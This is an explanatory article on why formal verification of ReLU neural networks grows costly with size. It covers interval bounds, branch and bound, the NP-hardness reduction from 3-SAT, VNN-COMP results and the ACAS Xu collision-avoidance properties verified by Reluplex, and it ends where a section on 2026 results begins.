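# The computational cost of formally verifying neural networks as they grow

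## What formal verification of a neural network checks, and what it costs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, usually with a computer program, that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The methods come from the verification of ordinary software. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces that practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. To Albarghouthi's knowledge, Pulina and Tacchella were the first to turn a neural network into constraints for a verifier, in 2010. Networks have since grown to billions of parameters, and it is far from obvious that verification can scale with them.

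### The network and the specification

A feed-forward network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In matrix form, a ReLU layer turns a vector x into ReLU(Ax + b), where A holds the weights and b the constants. Training sets the weights, and verification then takes them as given.

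Two ReLUs make a network small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For positive x, the first term equals x and the second is 0. For negative x, the first term is 0 and the second equals −x, so f(x) is the absolute value |x|.

A specification, or property, consists of an input set and an output condition. It holds if the output meets the condition for every input in the set. For example, a property of f could have all x between −1 and 1 as its input set and f(x) ≤ 1.5 as its condition. This property holds because |x| never exceeds 1 on that set.

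Specifications for image classifiers have the same two parts. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in grayscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The input set could be all pictures in which every pixel is within 0.1 of its value in one picture of a 7, and the condition could be that the network classifies all of them as 7. This specification is called local robustness, and the distance 0.1 is the perturbation radius, written ε.

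Local robustness is a much weaker property than correctness. Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could would probably not need a network. People can specify partial properties, such as that small changes to a picture do not change the answer, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a robot does not turn toward an obstacle.

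### Why testing is not enough

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Bollig gives two networks that show how this can mislead. One has three ReLUs and computes the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The other has the same shape, but its untidy weights make it hard to see what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93). A tester might well conclude that this network also computes the maximum, to within 2 percent.

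The last layer adds 0.07 to a positively weighted sum of three ReLU outputs, so the network's output can never fall below 0.07. For the input (−5, −3), the network returns exactly 0.07, but the maximum is −3. This input is a counterexample, meaning an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. One counterexample is enough to refute a property, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once.

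Passing tests cannot provide this kind of proof. For the picture of the 7, testing only the lowest and highest allowed values of every pixel would take 2^784 runs, about 10^236, and the worst picture might not be among them. Vojdani (2026), in the slides *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, describes the same tradeoff for software in general: testing produces concrete counterexamples but cannot show that bugs are absent, while formal verification produces proofs that a machine can check but requires a lot of modeling work.

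A verifier takes an instance, which consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. If it has no answer when the limit is reached, the result is a timeout, though some methods stop earlier. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a complete verifier may take too long to be useful.

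The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers on shared benchmarks every year since 2020. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark, although two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

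### Bounds and splitting

No verifier can try every x between −1 and 1, so it reasons about all of them together. Bound propagation does this by computing, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps one lowest and one highest value per neuron. For f it goes as follows:

- x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
- ReLU(x) therefore lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
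- Their sum lies in [0, 2].

The upper bound of 2 exceeds the 1.5 that the property allows, so it doesn't prove the property. The property still holds, because the true maximum is 1. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first ReLU and −1 in the second. *LipBaB* (2021) explains this "dependency problem" as interval arithmetic treating several occurrences of one variable as if they were independent, with errors that accumulate across layers. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, x + (−x) for x in [0, 1], which is always 0 but for which interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

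Loose bounds are still sound. The interval [0, 2] is a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can take and some that it cannot, so if the whole relaxation meets the condition, the network does too. But loose bounds can make some true properties impossible to prove, and better training cannot fully fix that. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers nine points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating labels. It proves that no network with one hidden layer can classify all nine and have interval arithmetic verify its robustness at radius 0.5, although some networks with one hidden layer are robust at that radius. Three points on a line are enough to prevent interval arithmetic from proving all the robustness that the points allow, whatever the network's depth.

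These limits apply to a single pass over the whole input set. A verifier that gets stuck can split the set and try again. For f, split at x = 0:

- If x lies in [0, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the sum is at most 1.
- If x lies in [−1, 0], the two terms change places, and the sum is again at most 1.

Both cases satisfy f(x) ≤ 1.5, and together they cover every input, so the property is proved. This method is called branch and bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the general procedure. The verifier computes bounds for a case and closes the case if the bounds prove the property. If it finds a counterexample, it stops the whole search. If neither happens, it splits the case further.

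The split worked because it removed the uncertainty about the ReLUs. On [−1, 1] both are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive, but on either half both are linear. Most verifiers for large inputs split on the sign of a ReLU's input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting the input space directly can produce a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For f, the two methods give the same split. ReLU splitting can also produce exponentially many cases, because a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons, according to *Learning to Split* (2025). Only the stable neurons need no splitting.

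### From two cases to a billion

Now add up n copies of f, each with its own input between −1 and 1:

g(x₁, …, xₙ) = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|

The property to prove is that g is at most 1.5n. The true maximum is n, so the property holds with plenty of room.

Without splits, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2n. Splitting a term at 0 lowers its bound from 2 to 1 in both branches, so the total bound after k splits is 2n − k. The total bound falls to 1.5n only when k is at least n/2, so every branch must split at least n/2 terms. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the search needs about 2^(n/2) cases.

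However the input set is cut, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with n. The set has 2^n corners, where every input is either 1 or −1. If a case contains a corner and leaves m inputs free to reach both 1 and −1, its interval bound is at least n + m, so the proof succeeds only if m is at most n/2. Such a case contains 2^m corners, which is at most 2^(n/2), so covering all 2^n corners takes at least 2^(n/2) cases.

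At an assumed speed of 100,000 cases a second, the search takes this long:

| Terms (n) | ReLUs | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1,024 | 0.01 seconds |
| 40 | 80 | about 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 60 | 120 | about 1.1 billion | 3 hours |
| 80 | 160 | about 1.1 trillion | 127 days |
| 100 | 200 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 357 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would solve n = 80 in about three hours. That speedup lets it handle only 20 more terms in the same time, or 40 more ReLUs, in a network that is tiny by modern standards.

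The work depends on the network's size and also on the gap between the bound in the property and the network's true maximum output. For the same network with n = 20, proving that the output is "at most 2n" needs no splits, while "at most 1.5n" needs 1,024 cases. Proving "at most n", which is also true, requires splitting every term and checking about a million cases. "At most 0.9n" is false, and one run with every input set to 1 refutes it.

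The example is also contrived, because linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs, prove "at most 1.5n" without any splits. Better bounds can therefore make an infeasible search trivial. As far as anyone knows, they cannot do so for every network, because exact verification is NP-hard. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially in the worst case.

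### Four costs

People who say that verification "does not scale" may be referring to different kinds of work. Four of these are computing one set of bounds, searching the cases, writing the specification, and building a trustworthy tool.

Computing one set of bounds is the least demanding of the four, at least with intervals. Albarghouthi notes that an operation such as adding two matrices becomes two additions, one for the lower limits and one for the upper. Doubling n in the example roughly doubles this work but squares the number of cases, which rises from 1,024 at n = 20 to about a million at n = 40. Machine time is roughly the work per set of bounds multiplied by the number of cases, and much of the research in the field involves doing more computation for each set of bounds in order to search fewer cases.

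That product is the computation needed for a single instance. Each local robustness instance covers one picture, so a test set of 10,000 pictures requires 10,000 instances. The usual summary of the results is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius.

Writing the specification takes human time. The specification for g took one line. For local robustness, a short script can generate the property from any picture and any ε, which is probably a major reason researchers have studied it so much. Other properties need someone who knows the application, and even an expert may miss cases. Albarghouthi is among the verification researchers who think specification is harder than verification.

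A verification tool is itself a program and may be wrong. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1, and Agate, an early implementation with a last-minute bug in its counterexample output, had the most, with 955. When tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the alleged counterexample, so they catch a false proof only if another tool has found a valid counterexample.

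Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network proved robust over real numbers may not be robust in finite precision. One response is to verify the actual code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compared general software verifiers on this task and found that the share of instances they solved fell to single-digit percentages for whole networks. Networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle, and some of the tools gave wrong verdicts.

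A verifier can also produce a proof certificate, a record that a small independent program can check, so that users need to trust only the checker. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how the verifier Marabou records its proof as a tree whose size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. For g with n = 60, a certificate based on intervals would have to list about a billion cases. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organizers name them as a longer-term goal.

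## Why exact verification is NP-hard: a logic problem written as a network

Interval arithmetic fails on the network g, but linear bounds settle it without a single split. There is strong reason to doubt that any method can settle every network that easily, because a hard logic problem can be rewritten as a small ReLU network for which finding a counterexample means solving the logic problem.

### NP and 3-SAT

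Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of data that a program can use to confirm the answer in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take far longer than checking it. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P.

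The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT, which concerns formulas whose variables can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. A satisfying assignment is a certificate, because anyone can check it clause by clause.

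A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, translating it into another problem in polynomial time proves that the other problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for that problem would then give fast algorithms for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

For neural networks, the yes-or-no problem is whether, given linear inequalities on a network's inputs and outputs, some input satisfies the input inequalities and produces an output that satisfies the output inequalities. Sälzer and Lange (2022) call this the reachability problem in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. If the output inequalities describe a failure, such an input is a counterexample, so a "yes" means that the network can fail. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP specification files also describe counterexamples,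 so a property holds if no input fits the description.

### Building the network

Take a formula with four variables and three clauses, which Sälzer and Lange and Bollig both use as their example:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause is true if its literals add up to at least 1, and a single ReLU turns that sum into a truth value:

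clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (sum of literals))

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause gets the value 0. If the sum is 1, 2 or 3, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gets the value 1. For the example, this gives:

- c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- c₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- c₃ = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network adds these up to an output y, which equals 3 exactly when the assignment makes every clause true.

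This construction is complete only if inputs are restricted to 0 and 1. A network's inputs are real numbers, and linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. If every variable is ½, then every literal is also ½, negated or not, so every clause sums to 1.5 and counts as true. This happens for any 3-SAT formula, including those that no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies.

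So each variable needs a check that it is really 0 or 1:

zᵢ = xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

Up to xᵢ = ½ the ReLU outputs 0 and zᵢ equals xᵢ. Above ½, zᵢ equals 1 − xᵢ. The result is 0 only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. (Sälzer and Lange use two ReLUs to compute the same function with the opposite sign.) Four inputs show how the parts work together:

| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | y | Each zᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
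| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | ½ |

The output condition is that y equals 3 and every zᵢ equals 0. Any satisfying assignment, written as 0s and 1s, is an input that meets this condition. In the other direction, suppose some input meets it. Its entries must all be 0 or 1, because every zᵢ is 0, and the corresponding assignment makes all three clauses true, because y is 3. A suitable input therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. (This formula is: 10 of its 16 assignments work.)

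The safety property is the negation of this condition: for every input between 0 and 1, either y is below 3 or some zᵢ is not 0. It holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

The network is easy to construct: it has one ReLU per clause and one per variable, or two per variable if the architecture has no direct path for xᵢ to the output. A verifier that settled every such instance in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is what it means for exact verification to be NP-hard.

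### One output, and a gap

The example has five outputs, but one is enough. Sälzer and Lange combine the clauses and the checks for a formula with n variables into a single number:

F(x) = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (the sum of ReLU(1 − (sum of literals)) over all clauses)

Each absolute value is a copy of the network g, shifted by ½. It is at most ½ on the input set and reaches ½ only if its variable is 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts a positive amount from F unless the clause is true. So F can reach n/2 only at a satisfying assignment, and the property "F stays below n/2" holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the clauses, F would reach n/2 at all 2ⁿ corners of the input set; the clauses lower it at every corner that doesn't satisfy the formula.

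A short calculation suggests that settling for an approximate answer does not help much. Suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable and that every clause has three different variables. Rounding each entry of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that leaves some clause false. Let D be the total distance by which rounding moved that clause's three variables. The absolute values add up to at most n/2 − D. The clause's literals add up to D, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − D. Therefore, F is at most n/2 − 1.

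The maximum of F is therefore either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, so an algorithm that estimated it to within 0.4 would decide 3-SAT. The calculation does not rule out an efficient algorithm for cruder estimates, since an error of 1 is small relative to n/2 when n is large. For networks with any number of layers, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, credit Weng and colleagues with a 2018 proof that even approximating a single output is hard.

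### The 2017 proof and its repair

Guy Katz and colleagues published a translation from 3-SAT in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, and Ruan and colleagues published another in 2018. Both groups concluded that the problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the conclusion but found that neither proof worked as written.

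The 2017 translation has a flaw in its check that a variable is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small number ε, to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to admit only values of x near 0 or near 1. But if ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs output 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange point out that, for any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 passes the check. Setting all variables to ½ would then make every formula look satisfiable.

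Ruan and colleagues used the sign of a number to represent true and false. This fails for a different reason, which is that adding the same amount to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also objected to the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the counterexample itself as the certificate, so that one could guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. But a certificate has to be short, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. In their 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues gave no reason why a counterexample with few digits should exist whenever any counterexample does. They repaired the 0-or-1 check in their own way in an extended version of the paper, but this second gap remained.

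### Guessing which ReLUs are active

Sälzer and Lange closed the gap with a different certificate. It has one bit per ReLU, which records whether the ReLU is active (its input is at least 0) or inactive. Once these bits are fixed, all the constraints are linear. An active ReLU contributes "input ≥ 0" and "output = input", and an inactive one contributes "input ≤ 0" and "output = 0". Together with the specification, these constraints form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

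One guess for the example is that the three clause ReLUs are inactive and that, among the four checks, only those for x₂ and x₃ are active. The checks then require 1 − x₂ = 0, 1 − x₃ = 0, x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0. The only candidate is (0, 1, 1, 0), which also satisfies the clause inequalities, so the guess is right. A wrong guess gives a linear program with no solution.

Short counterexamples therefore exist, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the program's size. The certificate Katz and colleagues had in mind works, though they did not give this reason.

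The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs whose state must be guessed. Checking each of the up to 2^N patterns of N ReLUs takes one linear program. If the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, no matter how many weights the network has. The state of a stable ReLU doesn't have to be guessed, so a network with a million ReLUs, of which 20 are unstable, needs at most about a million linear programs.

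Verifiers can also leave the guessing to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input a, Sälzer and Lange write a = y − s, where y and s are both at least 0, and add a variable t that can only be 0 or 1. The constraint y ≤ M(1 − t) forces y to 0 when t is 1, and s ≤ M′t forces s to 0 when t is 0. Either way, y equals ReLU(a). The constants M and M′ must be at least as large as a and −a can get, respectively, so this encoding needs bounds on every neuron before the solver can start. α,β-CROWN uses a formulation of this type for smaller networks, with its own tight bounds as the constants.

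### Simple networks and tiny input sets

Exact verification remains NP-hard under several mild restrictions that might seem to exclude the peculiar networks used in such proofs. The function F needs only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and constants come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one positive and 0, and also when no neuron has more than two inputs with nonzero weights. Verification is no easier for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because their layers are special cases of the same construction.

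Restricting the input set does not help either. Froese and colleagues prove hardness for one hidden layer and one output on every input set that contains some small ball, however small. (They describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open until then, but Sälzer and Lange had already settled it for inputs between 0 and 1.) Their proof starts from a problem about graphs instead of 3-SAT. Each edge of a graph has a weight, which may be negative, and the question is whether one can divide the points into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network is:

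φ(x) = the sum of wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges

If every point in one group has the value 1 and every point in the other has the value 0, then |xᵢ − xⱼ| is 1 for edges between the groups and 0 for all others, so φ is the total weight of the edges between them. For a triangle with weights w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −3, separating point 1 from the other two gives φ(1, 0, 0) = 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive. Froese and colleagues show that if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive for some division of the points into two groups.

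Because φ has no constants, shrinking the input by any factor shrinks the output by the same factor. For example, φ(1, 0, 0) is 1, so φ(0.001, 0, 0) is 0.001. So if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere at every distance from 0, and shifting the network can move this pattern to any point. For local robustness, this means that no choice of perturbation radius makes the worst case easy.

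Exact verification is easier when a network has few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 possible patterns of active and inactive ReLUs can occur. With m ReLUs and d inputs, the number of regions grows at most like m^d, which is polynomial in m for any fixed d. For the network φ and its relatives, Froese and colleagues show that at most 2m^(d−1) directions need checking. With 100 ReLUs, that is 200 directions for two inputs and 200 million for five. For a 784-pixel image, this limit is too large to be useful, and their other limit, 2^(m+1), is lower, at about 2.5 × 10^30. They leave open whether there is an algorithm whose running time depends on d only through a constant factor, and not through the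 power of m.

### Other kinds of network

Everything so far relies on ReLUs being piecewise linear. Many networks instead use smooth functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and for these it is unclear whether a complete verifier can exist. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) consider networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. They prove that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm that can decide whether any given statement about real numbers, built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function, is true. Alfred Tarski posed that problem in the 1950s, and it was still open when they wrote.

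Isac and colleagues report from earlier work that deciding whether a network's output can come within a given tolerance of a threshold is NP-complete with either sigmoids or ReLUs. Allowing a tolerance therefore reduces the difficulty of verifying smooth networks to about that of ReLU networks, but no lower.

Recurrent networks are even harder to verify. They read a sequence one element at a time and keep a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLUs in its hidden state, whether some input sequence drives the output to ½ or more. The proof stores binary fractions in the hidden state that gain digits as the sequence gets longer, so the network can compare two strings of any length. If the hidden neurons can output only 0 or 1, the hidden state has finitely many possible values and the problem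 becomes decidable.

Bollig remarks that researchers have hardly studied verification for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and gives no hardness theorem for them. But if a transformer has ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalization, setting its attention to contribute nothing leaves an ordinary ReLU network at each position, with a direct path from its input to its output. Verifying such transformers over continuous inputs is therefore at least as hard as verifying the 3-SAT networks above. Ordinary attention also uses exponentials, which adds the difficulty that Isac and colleagues describe. For text of a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, so one could in principle decide the problem by trying them all.

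### Short counterexamples and long proofs

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. Bollig classifies the opposite problem, proving that none exists, as coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. The distinction affects what verification can deliver.

For a formula with 100 variables, a counterexample consists of 100 zeros and ones. A proof that the formula is unsatisfiable could list all 2^100 assignments with a false clause for each, but no computer could store that list. Other proofs rule out many assignments at once, as branch and bound does when it closes a case early, and for many formulas these proofs are short. But if every unsatisfiable formula had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists believe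 is false.

If they are right, some networks have true properties whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial, in every format that a program can check efficiently. Faster search, even by very capable AI, would not shorten these proofs. An oracle that found the shortest proof instantly would still have to write it down, and someone would still have to run a checker over all of it.

Because of this asymmetry, VNN-COMP can settle disagreements between tools by checking the alleged counterexample. Even that check can be disputed when it uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a small tolerance. A property that holds could therefore have an accepted "violation", and two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organizers checked inputs with no tolerance.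 If the output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use the result against tools that had reported a proof.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Froese and colleagues state their hardness results with the usual proviso "unless P = NP", so a proof that the two classes are equal would remove the obstacle, at least in theory. NP-hardness alone also doesn't imply exponential time. That conclusion requires a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The translation turns each variable into one network input, so under this hypothesis worst-case verification would take time exponential in the number of inputs.

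A more practical limitation is that the theorem concerns algorithms that must be right about every network, and implies nothing about how hard any particular network is to verify. A company that wants to verify its own network has one that came from training and was not designed to encode a logic problem. Froese and colleagues prove hardness at every perturbation radius by using a network in which every ReLU switches exactly at the center of the input set, so every ReLU stays unstable however small the set becomes. In a network where no ReLU's input is exactly 0 at the center, all the ReLUs are stable at some small enough radius, and the proof is then a single linear calculation, though that radius may be too small to be useful.

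There are also three ways to avoid the difficulty the theorem describes. Users can settle for an incomplete verifier, such as interval arithmetic. Engineers can train a network to be easy to verify. And someone who understands why a network has a property may know a much shorter proof than a search would find.

How hard a network is to verify in practice depends on how it is written and on the verification method, not just on its size or the function it computes. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes from ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that takes a network and a property and turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. The property remains true, but verifiers take longer to prove it.

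Networks made from 3-SAT formulas are not always hard to verify either. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed 100 of them to VNN-COMP as the SAT ReLU benchmark, half from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones. Ladner and colleagues describe the construction, which is close to the one above. The formulas are random, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the clauses and one for the 0-or-1 checks. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses becomes a network with 100 inputs and 700 ReLUs.

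Such a formula has about 10^30 possible assignments, but 3-SAT solvers usually settle random formulas of this size within seconds, because setting one variable forces the values of many others. Manino knew all 100 answers in advance. The benchmark was built this way so that it could expose a false proof even if no other tool contradicted it. The organizers plan to explore using such known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

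## Ten properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting the table into certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks to imitate the table, and a prototype set of 45 small networks takes up less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier and used it to prove properties of these networks. Other researchers have tested their own verifiers on the same networks ever since.

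Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Six layers with 300 ReLUs in total lie between the inputs and outputs, and each network has about 13,000 weights and constants. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

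### What aviation could specify

Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the other aircraft, both in radians, and let the speeds be in feet per second. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict":

- Input set: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
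- Output condition: the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five

At these speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower:

- Input set: ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60
- Output condition: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500

Aviation engineers could write such properties because every input is a physical quantity with a known range, and because they know what a pilot should do in many situations. They also had the lookup table as a reference.

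Even so, some of the properties needed correction. Property 2 states that, for the same inputs as in property 1, "clear of conflict" never has the highest (worst) score. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the behavior later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may score "clear of conflict" badly even if the intruder is far away.

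Katz and colleagues did not test property 3 on three of the 45 networks. The system uses these three when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least 60 seconds, so flying straight on is presumably fine. VNN-COMP now checks the property on all 45 networks, and the property fails on three, apparently the same ones.

Checking property 8 revealed a fault in the network. The property requires the network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The verifier found an input for which the network violated this property and gave a different advisory from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

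### Splitting only when repairs fail

With 300 ReLUs, solving one linear program for every pattern of active and inactive neurons could take 2^300 programs. Reluplex is designed to avoid most of this work. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that satisfy all the equations but may lie outside their bounds. It moves one variable at a time back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change within its own bounds to correct it, there is no solution.

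Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree temporarily. It repairs a disagreement by changing one of the two. The worked example of Katz and colleagues has the same equations as the network f from the first section, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0:

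1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so Reluplex raises the first of these to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Everything is now consistent, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without deciding in advance whether either ReLU was active.

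Repairs can also loop, so Reluplex splits on a ReLU once it has repaired it five times. After each split it tightens the bounds on other variables, which can make more ReLUs stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can sometimes trace the contradiction to an earlier split and undo several splits at once. Because it splits when repairs fail, Reluplex is complete in theory, but the same paper proves the problem NP-hard, so the worst case is likely to be slow.

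Reluplex worked much better than general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues compared it with five of them on eight simple problems from two of the networks. Every problem had a solution, and the time limit was four hours per problem. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three quickly but timed out on the five that required splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks.

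### Ten days of computing in 2017

The ten properties were harder to verify. Katz and colleagues ran 171 instances and got an answer for 166, which took about ten days of computing time. Property 1 accounted for almost half of this. It held for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and the other four runs did not finish. Property 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network. Property 7, which states that the network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large, also ended without an answer. Its input set covers almost every position and speed that the network can receive.

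The proof of property 6 took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, or three splits per second. The number of splits was a tiny fraction of 2^300, but each split was slow because it could require many simplex steps.

Verification time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one network at five inputs. For one of these inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at a perturbation radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. Increasing the radius tenfold increased the time about 2,400-fold.

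### Seconds in 2026

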